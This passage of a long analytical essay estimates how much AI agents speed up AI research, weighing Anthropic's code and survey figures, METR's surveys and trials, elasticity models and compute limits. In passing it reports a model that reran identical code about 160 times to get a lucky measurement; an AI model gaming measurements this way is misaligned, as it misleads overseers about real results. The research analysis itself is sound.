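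According to the registered plan, the workshops also encouraged founders to put AI into the products they sold, so some of the additional revenue may have come from more attractive products. The experiment also didn't assign anyone to reorganise. It compared founders who studied redesigns of whole workflows with founders who didn't. Nielsen writes that the startups that redesigned whole workflows earned 90% more revenue, but some of the founders who studied redesigns may have only added a few uses of AI.

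The control group in the experiment had also adopted AI and had found an average of six uses for it, so the result is mainly evidence about the benefit of knowing where to use AI, rather than the benefit of having it. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) misses this distinction when it summarises the result as showing that startups that adopt AI internally do better than those that don't.

An AI company also differs greatly from startups with a median team of four, which have few handoffs to remove and few old habits to change. Buteau points out in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that large companies with established procedures will probably resist reorganisation more. They may also have more to gain from it, since they have more unnecessary steps. The experiment lasted ten weeks, which is long enough to see whether people build things faster but too short to learn whether they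 later struggle to repair what they built.

### Why the famous cases mislead

Ford's story is still told because it suited the people who collected it. According to the magazine strategy+business, researchers at Index, the consulting firm that worked with Hammer, built a "data bank of workflow redesign anecdotes", which became the foundation of a new consulting business. Consultants who want to sell redesign have little reason to save examples in which it achieved nothing.

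Stories also tend to become more impressive when people repeat them. Hammer limited the 75% cut to the places where Ford had introduced its new process, but the magazine wrote that Ford eliminated three-quarters of its accounts payable staff. This can happen even with a randomised experiment. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, illustrates the startup results with a company that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the programme, though most of the 515 companies probably had no such growth.

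The electrification figures are less affected by this problem because they cover all of American manufacturing, including factories that gained little. But economists chose to study electricity because it transformed industry, and fewer historians study technologies that were expected to reorganise work but never did.

Suppose 100 companies redesign their work. Five become four times as productive, 35 become 1.5 times as productive and 60 gain nothing. On average, the companies become about 1.3 times as productive, but anyone who has read only about the five would expect a factor of 4. Since nobody knows the real proportions, Ford's result is evidence that a factor of 4 is possible in one department, and it belongs near the top of an estimator's range.

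## What do measurements from AI companies and developers show?

None of these reorganisations took place at a company that trains leading AI models. The most detailed public figures from such a company are Anthropic's, and they seem to contradict one another.

| Figure | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | Lines of code merged per contributor per day | Second quarter of 2026, compared with 2021–2024 |
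| About 4 times | Research staff's own estimates of their output with AI, compared with no AI | March 2026 |
| Less than 2 times | Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its overall progress | April 2026 |
| 26% | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | August 2026 |

Each figure measures something different, so all four could be accurate. None of them is a direct measurement of researcher uplift.

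### Merged code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code.

The comparison period is not quite clear, because one passage compares 2026 with 2021–2025 and another with 2024 alone. Output had already risen during 2025, so including that year would make the increase look smaller. The figure is also an average across contributors, so a few people who run many agents could account for much of the increase. Anthropic says 8 is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

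Some of the additional code is work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic had not assigned anyone to spend four years on those errors, which suggests that fixing them was worth less than four years of an engineer's time. Measures of merged code still include every fix, and measures of uplift on new tasks include all four years.

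### The staff survey

The figure of 4 comes from a poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as without AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude Cadillac tasks. But METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current work would take without AI. In that case, their answers would measure the uplift on new tasks. Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower than 4.

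Ryan Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research, April 2026) criticised the figure before Anthropic had published details of the question. Greenblatt pointed out that a fourfold gain could mean AI is as useful as having every employee think, write and hold meetings four times as fast. It could also mean AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, which would help much less because people have to coordinate. Or it could mean only that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

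Greenblatt himself guessed about 1.55 for the first meaning, which is the closest to researcher uplift, and 1.75 for engineering work alone. He had low confidence in both numbers. He also believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would give an answer closer to 1.5 than to 4. This is an outsider's impression, but the gap between 1.55 and 4 shows that the published survey leaves the size of the speedup largely uncertain.

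### The pace of progress

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, roughly by fitting two years of progress into one. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview (the document that describes its tests of the model), Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached this threshold. The company combined the survey's uplift of about 4 with its estimate of how much progress depends on researchers' output, and calculated a research speedup below 2. The speedup can be smaller than the uplift because faster researchers still need computing power to test their ideas at scale.

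The multiplier is an estimate, though, and the card's main measurement seems at first to contradict it. Anthropic combines its models' scores on hundreds of benchmarks into one number and tracks how quickly it rises. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, it rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which earlier model marks the start of the period. The trend line has few data points, and the score for Mythos Preview is particularly uncertain because most benchmarks were too easy for it.

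Anthropic attributes the faster rise to human research. It interviewed the people behind the main advances, who said that the AI models of the time had not significantly helped them. The company calls this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate publicly. It also investigated several claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. It found that the contributions were real, but smaller than first thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan.

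The conclusion rested mainly on a judgment that Mythos Preview could not replace Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones. In a separate survey of 18 people, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. This is good evidence against full automation but weaker evidence against a large speedup. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* later criticised the argument in Anthropic's February risk report, which covered earlier models, for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated. In the April card, Anthropic does consider this possibility but calls it unlikely by default.

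### The share of work that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

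By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February according to Mint, or 1% in March according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above by August, but none of the work that Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

The index shows that delegation is increasing quickly, but a speedup can't be calculated from it without knowing how the mix of work changed. Converting the 26% into a speedup of 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, would assume that supervising Claude takes no time and that the 26% refers to the old mix of work. Anthropic built the index from records of current work, such as Slack messages. Suppose people handed over tasks that used to take 5 of every 100 hours, and then had Claude do seven times as much of that work. Measured by how long the work would take people, Claude would lead 35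 of 130 hours, or 27%, even though people had handed over only 5% of the old work.

### From code to researcher uplift

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated in July 2026 what an eightfold increase in code output implies about researcher uplift. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI speeds up only coding, and that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. He then works backward through the constant-elasticity formula for uplift in value to find the coding speedup that would lead researchers to produce eight times as much code.

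The amount of code depends both on how fast people code and on how long they spend on it. If M is the factor by which code output rises, g is the speedup of an hour of coding, U is researcher uplift and σ is the elasticity of substitution, then:

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Setting M to 8 and choosing a value for σ determines both g and U. Three of Kwa's results are:

| σ | Speedup of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
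|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

At σ = 0.5, additional code can't replace much other work, so researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on coding. They would merge eight times as much code only if coding became about 23 times faster, which would free many hours for other work. At σ = 2, extra code is so useful that researchers spend most of their time on coding, and a speedup of less than 5 times is enough to produce the same increase. The uplift is almost the same in both cases because the coding speedup is smaller when extra code is more valuable.

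This is better than starting from the speedup. If an analyst knew only that coding went eight times faster, the same formula would give an uplift of 2.18 at σ = 0.5 and 4.50 at σ = 2. Kwa therefore recommends measuring how much code people produce, because that also reflects how they chose to spend their time.

The close agreement is partly luck, because the elasticity matters least when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4, and 8 is near that value. If output had risen by a factor of 20, the same range of elasticities would give an uplift anywhere from 3.4 to 6.0. The method will therefore become less precise if Anthropic's output keeps growing, and Kwa's extrapolation puts the factor above 10 by the end of June 2026.

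The share of time researchers used to spend coding affects the result much more. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is quite uncertain about it. With σ = 1, the uplift is 8 raised to the power of that share. The uplift would be 2.30 if coding took 40% of the time, as in the 100-hour project, and exactly 2 if it took a third. So even if every new line is as good as an old one, uplift exceeds 2 only if coding took more than about a third of researchers' time. The experts at the Georgetown workshop had no reliable breakdown of researchers' time to confirm that it did.

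AI may also help with work other than coding. If that work went 1.3 times faster, Kwa's estimate at σ = 1 would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

### Why fixed proportions don't fit the data

A fixed-task estimate assumes σ = 0, and at that value Kwa's calculation has no solution. Suppose a team spends 50 of every 100 hours on coding and 50 on other work. If coding took no time, the team could do at most twice as much other work. With σ = 0, each unit of research needs a fixed amount of code, so the team could use at most twice as much code, but Anthropic reports eight times as much.

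Fixed proportions could still hold if each new line of code did at most a quarter of the work of an old one. They could also hold if AI had made all the other work at least four times faster, but then research output would have risen as much as code output, by a factor of 8, and neither Anthropic nor Kwa believes it has. So unless new lines of code do much less work than old ones, the proportions of the work have changed.

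Kwa goes further and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. At σ = 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times faster and take up only 3.5% of people's time, which he finds implausible. His lower bound is hard to reconcile with the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated for software production. At that value, Anthropic's eightfold rise would require coding to be about 270 times faster and take up 1.5% of working time. The discrepancy may arise because their estimate describes successive stages of producing software, whereas an AI researcher can often replace careful thought with another experiment, or because much of Anthropic's new code is worth less than its old code.

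The rise in merged code is therefore good evidence that researchers don't keep doing tasks in the old proportions, so a fixed-task estimate leaves out a real change. The rise doesn't prove that the value of their research grew as much as Kwa's formula implies, because the amount of merged code can increase far more than its usefulness does.

### Longer and less useful code

Kwa tries two corrections. First, he divides code into low-stakes code, such as a quick script, and high-stakes code that other work depends on. He assumes that AI speeds up low-stakes code much more and that neither kind can easily replace the other. For example, if the old coding time was split evenly between the two, AI would speed up low-stakes code by a factor of 22.6 and high-stakes code by a factor of 2.8, and researcher uplift would be 2.49. As he raises the low-stakes share from 30% to 90%, uplift falls from 2.66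 to 2.33.

Kwa then adjusts for verbosity, since AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and some without. They added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on the tasks where they could use AI. Kwa takes a middle value of 1.83, which he admits is shaky. This reduces the increase in code from 8 times to about 4.4 times, and the range for uplift to 1.84–2.08.

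He doubts that verbosity could explain much more than that. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. He estimates that AI already wrote most of the code at the start of this period, so a switch from concise human code to wordier AI code can't explain most of the later rise. However, code may become more bloated as it gets easier to produce, because researchers no longer have time to read it.

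Neither correction fully covers code that works but hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method as a single check. The Mythos Preview card describes a more extreme case, in which the model optimised a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. Counting experiments would have overstated how productive that session was.

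If people choose their work sensibly, their choices set a lower limit on the value of such code. AI speeds up most METR staff by a factor of less than 25 when they write it. If they prefer an hour of this work to an hour of writing important code by hand, the code they produce must be worth at least 1/25 as much as important code that would take as long to write by hand. This limit is very low. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to write unneeded code, but people may still code more than is useful because they enjoy it.

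Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree, including Nate Rush, who commented on a draft. Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on one measure. He suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as human code and that about half of it might have little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code. If coding previously took half the time and σ = 1, that gives an uplift of about 1.6, close to Greenblatt's guess from April.

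The disagreement is therefore about how much an average new line of code is worth compared with an old one. If it is worth about a third as much, the uplift is 1.6. If it is worth half as much, the uplift is 2, and if it is worth the same, 2.83. Anthropic could narrow this range by having people examine a random sample of merged changes and judge how many would have been worth the effort of writing without AI. It could also publish how much time researchers now spend on coding, which would show whether σ is above or below 1. Many of its staff, though not all, believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. Their opinions help show whether the code is well written, but not whether anyone needed it.

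### What technical workers report

METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. They reported median gains of 3 times in speed and 1.4 to 2 times in value. The result for value is a range because METR asked about it in three ways.

One question asked how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, the team would need to replace them. The third asked what fraction of the value they could have produced without AI. METR designed the first and third questions to get roughly matching answers, but the answers differed noticeably. Many respondents evidently find it hard to put a number on value, and changing the wording alone can shift the result as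 much as a new generation of models might.

METR had expected an even larger gap between speed and value because it thought many respondents, such as academics building small websites, would be spending time on Cadillac tasks.

If Anthropic's figure of 4 measures speed, as METR suspects, reducing it in the same proportion as the medians in METR's survey gives a rough estimate of the gain in value, 1.9 to 2.7. This overlaps with Kwa's ranges but supports them only weakly, because the conversion assumes that Anthropic's researchers resemble METR's respondents, and both surveys could exaggerate the gain.

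The sample is probably unusual. METR found participants mainly on GitHub and X, in academic directories and among its staff's contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have stronger opinions about AI than those who didn't. METR paid about 70% of the participants, and the average payment was $200. It removed ten people whose answers were badly inconsistent, but that check would not catch answers that were consistent but wrong.

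METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They may have been more careful because they knew that developers in an earlier METR trial had overestimated their gains. Alternatively, they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less in their jobs. METR leans weakly toward the first explanation, which would mean that the other groups' answers are too high.

METR also found the largest claims doubtful. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions didn't match what agents could do. A fifth person seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The remaining two gave too little detail to judge.

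Respondents also estimated their past and future gains, with medians of 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. The rise is plausible, but METR's randomised trial from early 2025 gives a reason to doubt even the 1.3 estimate.

### METR's developer trials

In METR's trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. They chose the tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

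The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because the data come from February to June 2025, when agents were much weaker and many developers had little practice with them. The result still shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all, which is a reason for caution in treating survey answers as measurements.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first trial. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks in total.

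| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

For the returning developers, 18% less time means a speedup of 1.22. Both newer intervals are consistent with no effect. When METR published these results in February 2026, it said they were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI and that it was changing the study design.

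The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusal more likely. Between 30% and 50% of the developers who joined said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

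Holding back even a few such tasks can hide most of the speedup. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 5 hours with or without AI, and one that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. All ten would take 47 hours with AI and 65 hours without, a speedup of 1.38 times. If she submits only the nine ordinary tasks, the trial will show no speedup.

Some developers who submitted tasks didn't finish the ones they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those. Others did different work when they could use AI, such as writing more tests or documentation. The time difference then doesn't compare equivalent work. Some developers also reported shifting toward tasks that suit agents, which adds to the problem.

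Recorded hours became unreliable when developers used several agents at once. If a developer supervises two agents on separate tasks for the same hour and records an hour for each, she logs two hours but spends only one, so her records understate her speedup by half. METR thinks its estimates are probably below the true effect, but says they are only very weak evidence of its size.

Even a trial without these problems would mostly measure task acceleration. A developer allowed to use AI on a random half of her tasks can't drop a handoff or merge several steps into one job for an agent, because her way of working must also suit the other half. METR is considering randomising developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Those with AI could then reorganise their own work, but METR expects even fewer people would agree to take part.

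## Does a rebuilt workflow also relieve the limits set by computing power and experiment time?

Experiments need chips and can take days or weeks to finish, so even a perfect trial of developers' time would not measure the speed of AI research. If researchers became twice as productive overnight but had the same chips, they would have twice as many ideas and no more capacity to test them. They could pick the best ideas to test, so research would speed up, but probably by less than a factor of 2.

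### Converting uplift into research speedup

In his July note for METR, Kwa uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt:

research speedup = labour speedup^0.55 × compute growth^0.45

Labour speedup is the same as researcher uplift. Compute growth is the factor by which the computing power for experiments increases. The exponents add up to 1 because Greenblatt assumes that researchers working ten times as fast with ten times the computing power would make progress ten times as fast. If computing power stays constant, the second term is 1.

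The table applies the rule to the 100-hour project with constant computing power. The last two columns use other exponents that Greenblatt considers "somewhat plausible".

| Version of the project | Labour speedup | Research speedup | If the labour exponent is 0.3 | If it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganised, with much new work | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.12 | 1.31 |
| Fixed-task estimate | 1.72 | 1.35 | 1.18 | 1.46 |
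| Reorganised, with no new work | 2.63 | 1.70 | 1.34 | 1.97 |

An error in the estimated labour speedup gets proportionally smaller when the estimate is converted into a research speedup. If the true labour speedup is 2.63, a fixed-task estimate of 1.72 is 35% too low, but the research speedup calculated from it is only 21% too low.

The opposite happens when an analyst works backward from a research speedup to the uplift it requires. Doubling the pace of research requires an uplift of 3.52 with Greenblatt's exponents, 2.7 if the labour exponent is 0.7, and 10 if it is 0.3.

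The exponents are Greenblatt's own judgment. In his post for Redwood Research, he says he is uncertain about them and trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30 times. There is little other evidence. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that ten times as much computing power would make the programme about five times faster. That implies an exponent of 0.7 for computing power, which leaves 0.3 for labour.

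Company spending is another clue. When a company divides its budget well, each input's exponent equals its share of spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this relation and cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests a labour exponent of about 0.33. This is probably too low for Greenblatt's rule, because salaries pay for more researchers, and speeding up existing researchers is worth more than hiring others they must coordinate with. Still, both clues suggest an exponent below 0.55.

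AI progress as a whole speeds up less than research does, because some of that progress comes from larger training runs. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt guessed that AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. The second figure is lower because engineering is only part of researchers' work, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms account for only part of progress, perhaps 60 to 80% by his estimate.

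Kwa compares his figure of 3.52 with Anthropic's threshold, which refers to a doubling of overall progress. Greenblatt estimates that this doubling requires an uplift of about 5.3. Anthropic put the requirement at roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would be about 40 if it meant the staff survey's figure of 4. Greenblatt doubts that the requirement is that high, but Anthropic has not published its model, so nobody outside the company can check.

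Computing power also grows for reasons that have little to do with how researchers use agents. Kwa says it is tripling every year, which by the rule makes research about 1.6 times faster. In one of his examples, computing power grows eightfold in two years while uplift reaches 3.52. Research becomes 5.1 times faster, but AI's help accounts for only a factor of 2 of that speedup. An analyst who compares progress in two years has to remove the effect of the added computing power first.

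### More findings from the same chips

The rule assumes that each finding needs a fixed amount of computing power, much as a fixed-task estimate assumes a fixed list of tasks. A redesigned workflow can change that amount.

Suppose a team has enough computing power for 100 runs a month. Bugs ruin 20 of them, and one in ten of the rest produces a useful finding, so the team gets 8 findings. If agents test the code in short trials first and bugs ruin only 5 runs, the team gets 9.5. If it also stops half of its runs at the halfway point, without losing any findings, it can do 133 runs on the same chips and get about 12.7 findings.

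The team now gets 1.58 times as many findings from its chips. Under Greenblatt's rule, this is equivalent to having 1.58 times the computing power, which multiplies the research speedup by 1.23. The gain is smaller than 1.58 because people must also design and interpret the additional runs. With a labour speedup of 2.63, this gain raises the research speedup from 1.70 to 2.09.

This adjustment can count the same gain twice. When chips are scarce, faster researchers still help partly because they have time to plan better experiments, and the labour exponent should already include that benefit. An analyst should add only savings that come from the new workflow itself, such as an automatic check that stops faulty runs.

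Agents can also increase the computing power needed for each finding. A person might think for a day and test one idea, while an agent tries dozens of variants and keeps the best. Forty variants, each run at a twentieth of full size, use twice as much computing power as a single full-size run. If every finding took twice as much computing power, the research speedup for the reorganised project would fall from 1.70 to 1.25, below the 1.35 calculated from the fixed-task estimate.

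The agents need chips too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said that the share of research computing power used for internal coding inference (running models to write code) had grown 100-fold over the previous six months. Cunningham and colleagues quote this statement and take the growth as a sign that AI has become far more valuable in research.

It doesn't show how much computing power the agents took from experiments. Their share of computing power can't have started above 1%, but it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.3% to 30%. Experiments lose almost nothing in the first case, but in the second they lose 30% of their computing power, which slows research by 15% under Greenblatt's rule. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what companies spend on inference for research.

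### Waiting for results

Greenblatt's rule also leaves out the time an experiment takes to run. Twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments at once, but a researcher who needs one result before planning the next step may wait just as long.

Suppose the 100 hours of work on the example project take one researcher two and a half weeks, and the runs take another two and a half. Reorganising the work cuts her part to 38 hours, or just under a week, so the project takes about three and a half weeks instead of five. She can work on other projects during the runs, so with enough chips she may finish 2.63 times as many projects. But each answer arrives only 1.45 times sooner, and any project that depends on it has to wait. If the team also halved the length of the runs, answers would arrive 2.27 times sooner.

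Training a new model takes even longer. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training runs can take three months or more. At that pace, if each generation could start training only after the previous one finished, a company could produce at most four a year, however fast its researchers worked.

Companies could get around this by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, or by training more efficiently. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* says that better algorithms have already made experiments and training runs more efficient, and argues that AI could keep shortening them. They will get shorter only if companies use the efficiency to finish sooner. Companies may prefer to train a larger model in the same three months, just as Gustafson's computer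 users ran bigger problems instead of waiting less.

### Can labour replace computing power?

How much a rebuilt workflow can relieve a shortage of chips depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. Greenblatt's rule assumes an elasticity of 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years computing power became much cheaper relative to staff. The more companies increased their computing power per employee in response, the higher the elasticity.

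They got two contradictory answers. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which means labour and computing power replace each other easily. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at near the scale of the leading models, it was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. The answers differ because leading models grew so quickly that an experiment at their scale became more expensive relative to wages, even as each unit of computation became cheaper.

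With Greenblatt's exponents as the starting weights, a labour speedup of 2.63 would give a research speedup of 1.82 if the elasticity is 2.58, and no speedup if it is 0. An analyst who doesn't know the elasticity therefore can't tell whether the reorganisation sped up research substantially or not at all.

The data are too weak to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power companies used for research, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. They say this assumption, which fixes the number of large experiments, could make the lower estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 and final training runs 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to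 three. The headcounts also include staff who don't do research, and many of the wage figures come from sources such as job postings.

The answer depends partly on whether experiments have to grow along with the leading models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at much larger scales, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small ones, and more research could improve those methods. Whitfill and Wu's formula includes a term for how much smaller than full size an experiment can be while remaining as informative, which they hold fixed over time. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, a company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A redesign that improved extrapolation would raise this term, so an elasticity estimated from past behaviour could exaggerate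 the future shortage of computing power.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with the same computing power as today's companies but fewer researchers and less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with many automated researchers to make much more. But a large slowdown in the first case doesn't guarantee a large speedup in the second. With Greenblatt's weights and an elasticity of 0.5, researchers who worked ten times slower would cut progress to about a sixth, while researchers who worked ten times faster would only double it.

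Cunningham and colleagues suggest experiments in which a company randomly gives its teams different amounts of labour and computing power. An easier method is to ask managers how many times as much progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Under Greenblatt's rule, the answers would be about 1.46, 1.37 and 2 respectively, though the first might be slightly lower because larger teams need more coordination.

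### Machines and people on one budget

A company can also respond to agents by changing what it buys. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a research organisation that divides a fixed budget between people and machines (AI and any other research equipment). People can do every task, and machines can do some of them. The pace of progress depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how good they are at those tasks, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

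The result resembles the earlier formula for uplift in value, with money in place of time. As in Hulten's theorem, the gain from a small improvement in machines depends on their share of spending. Suppose that share is 40% and the elasticity between tasks is 0.5. Machines that become 100 times as productive make progress 2.44 times as fast, but their share of spending drops to about 6%, so another 1% improvement speeds up progress by only 0.06%. Even infinitely productive machines would make progress only 2.78 times as fast. Progress can exceed that limit only if machines take over more of the tasks.

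*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion with a model of growth across several sectors. In the model, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough.

Jones assumes that tasks complement one another, so his model can't settle the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. He also takes the price of machines as given, which suits a laboratory buying microscopes better than AI companies competing for the same chips. In his model, tasks can pass from people to machines but none disappear, so a redesign could raise his limit of 2.78 too.

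### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better AI speeds up research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that for that to happen, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

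They get this threshold from two rough estimates. The first is that 1% more research effort yields about 1% better algorithms, since the efficiency of AI algorithms and total research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The second is that 1% better algorithms add about 0.065 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15% (1/0.065).

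To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that uplift was about 1 with the earlier model and take a figure of 4 for the later one from the Anthropic staff survey. This works out to a gain of about 9% per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09), which is below the threshold. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft."

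Cunningham and colleagues think an uplift of 4 is very likely too high. They also point out that research output rises less than uplift does. The table shows how the 9% changes for other values of uplift, before and after applying Greenblatt's rule.

| Uplift | Gain per point | Gain per point after Greenblatt's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 5.9% | 3.2% |
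| 4 (staff survey) | 9.1% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 15.5% | 8.2% |

Because the calculation spreads the uplift over 16 points, even a large error in the uplift changes the result by only a few percentage points. Halving the uplift from 4 to 2 lowers the gain from 9% to 4.4%. A 15% gain would require an uplift of roughly 10, or more than 50 after Greenblatt's rule.

But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If uplift had stayed at 1 for the first eight points and then risen to 4 over the last eight, the gain over those last eight would be 19% per point before applying Greenblatt's rule and 10% after. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

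The threshold is uncertain too. Chan and colleagues cite estimates from three areas of AI research in which 1% more effort improves algorithms by 1.2% to 1.9%. Those values would lower the threshold to between 8% and 13%. At the bottom of that range, the original 9% would meet the threshold, but the 3.2% calculated from Kwa's estimate would not.

Reorganisation adds another error, because some of the uplift since February 2025 came from people changing how they work, and the calculation attributes all of it to better models. Suppose uplift reached 2.5, but would have reached only 1.8 with the old workflow. The gain per point from the models alone would then be 3.7% instead of 5.9%. The difference matters for a forecast because a company can't remove the same handoff again when the next model arrives. But if better models make each new round of reorganisation possible, subtracting its effect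 would make the feedback look too weak.

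## How can an estimate allow for work that is still being reorganised?

To tell how much of a gain came from better models and how much from reorganisation, a company needs a record of how the work changed. That record consists of the share of time people spent on each task before agents, and a list of what they do now and what they have stopped doing.

### From a task list to a range

The first step is to choose a unit of output that fits both old and new projects. A finished piece of research, such as a question about training that the team has answered well enough to act on, is a better unit than lines of code or merged changes, because agents change how much each line or change is worth. The total hours should include time spent on abandoned projects. Otherwise, a team whose agents start ten projects and finish two will look faster than it is.

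The next step is to record the hours per finished project before and after the change. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that classifies what researchers have on their screens, with separate categories for prompting agents, reviewing their output and debugging their behaviour. The software could count each working hour once even if several agents are running, which METR's developers found hard to do by hand. It would miss time spent thinking away from the screen, and staff may object to it on privacy grounds. A company should also group projects by starting date. Short projects finish first, so counting every project finished soon after a change makes the new workflow look too fast.

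The marking comes next. Suppose the team on the 100-hour project has stopped watching runs and now uses one agent to write the code and analyse the results.

| Task | Hours before | With agents, old steps | Hours now | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and designing experiments | 20 | 20 | 20 | Kept |
| Coding | 40 | 8 | 8 | Accelerated |
| Watching runs | 10 | 10 | 0 | Removed |
| Analysis | 15 | 5 | 0 | Merged with coding |
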